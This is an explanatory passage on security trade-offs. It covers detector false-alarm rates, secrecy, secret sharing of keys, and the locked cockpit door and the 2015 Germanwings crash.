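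Each added detector also produces false alarms. Suppose a company has 10,000 harmless events a day and each detector wrongly flags 2% of them, independently. One detector produces 200 false alarms a day, and four produce about 780 if any one of them can raise the alarm. Requiring at least two detectors to agree cuts this to about 23, but an attacker then has to evade only three detectors instead of all four. The right setting depends on how many alarms staff can check properly, because a detector adds no protection if nobody reads its alarms.

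Secrecy can protect a site from attack, but it also makes it harder for the public and helpful outsiders to find out that a defence is poor, and it can protect officials from embarrassment. Hiding only the details that are easy to change limits these problems, because outside experts can still examine the general design.

The hardest conflicts arise when a measure protects against opponents but makes accidents worse, or the other way round. Keeping spare copies of a secret key protects against losing it, but each copy is another one to steal. Littlewood and Strigini mention secret sharing, which eases the conflict by splitting the key into pieces so that, for example, any three of five are enough to rebuild it but two reveal nothing.

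| Arrangement | Owner loses the key | Thief gets the key |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 10% | 10% |
| Five full copies | 0.001% | 41% |
| Five pieces, any three needed | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Secret sharing is better than a single copy on both counts, though the owner has to gather three pieces before using the key, which could be too slow in an emergency.

A cockpit door can't be split in this way. Airlines strengthened their doors after September 11 to keep hijackers out. Designers also worried about pilots falling unconscious, so they gave the crew outside an emergency code. But a hijacker might force someone to reveal the code, so a pilot inside could override it. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. Many airlines then required two people in the cockpit at all times, so a flight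 attendant usually came in when a pilot left. This makes it harder for a pilot to act alone, but it also means opening the door more often and trusting more people in the cockpit.
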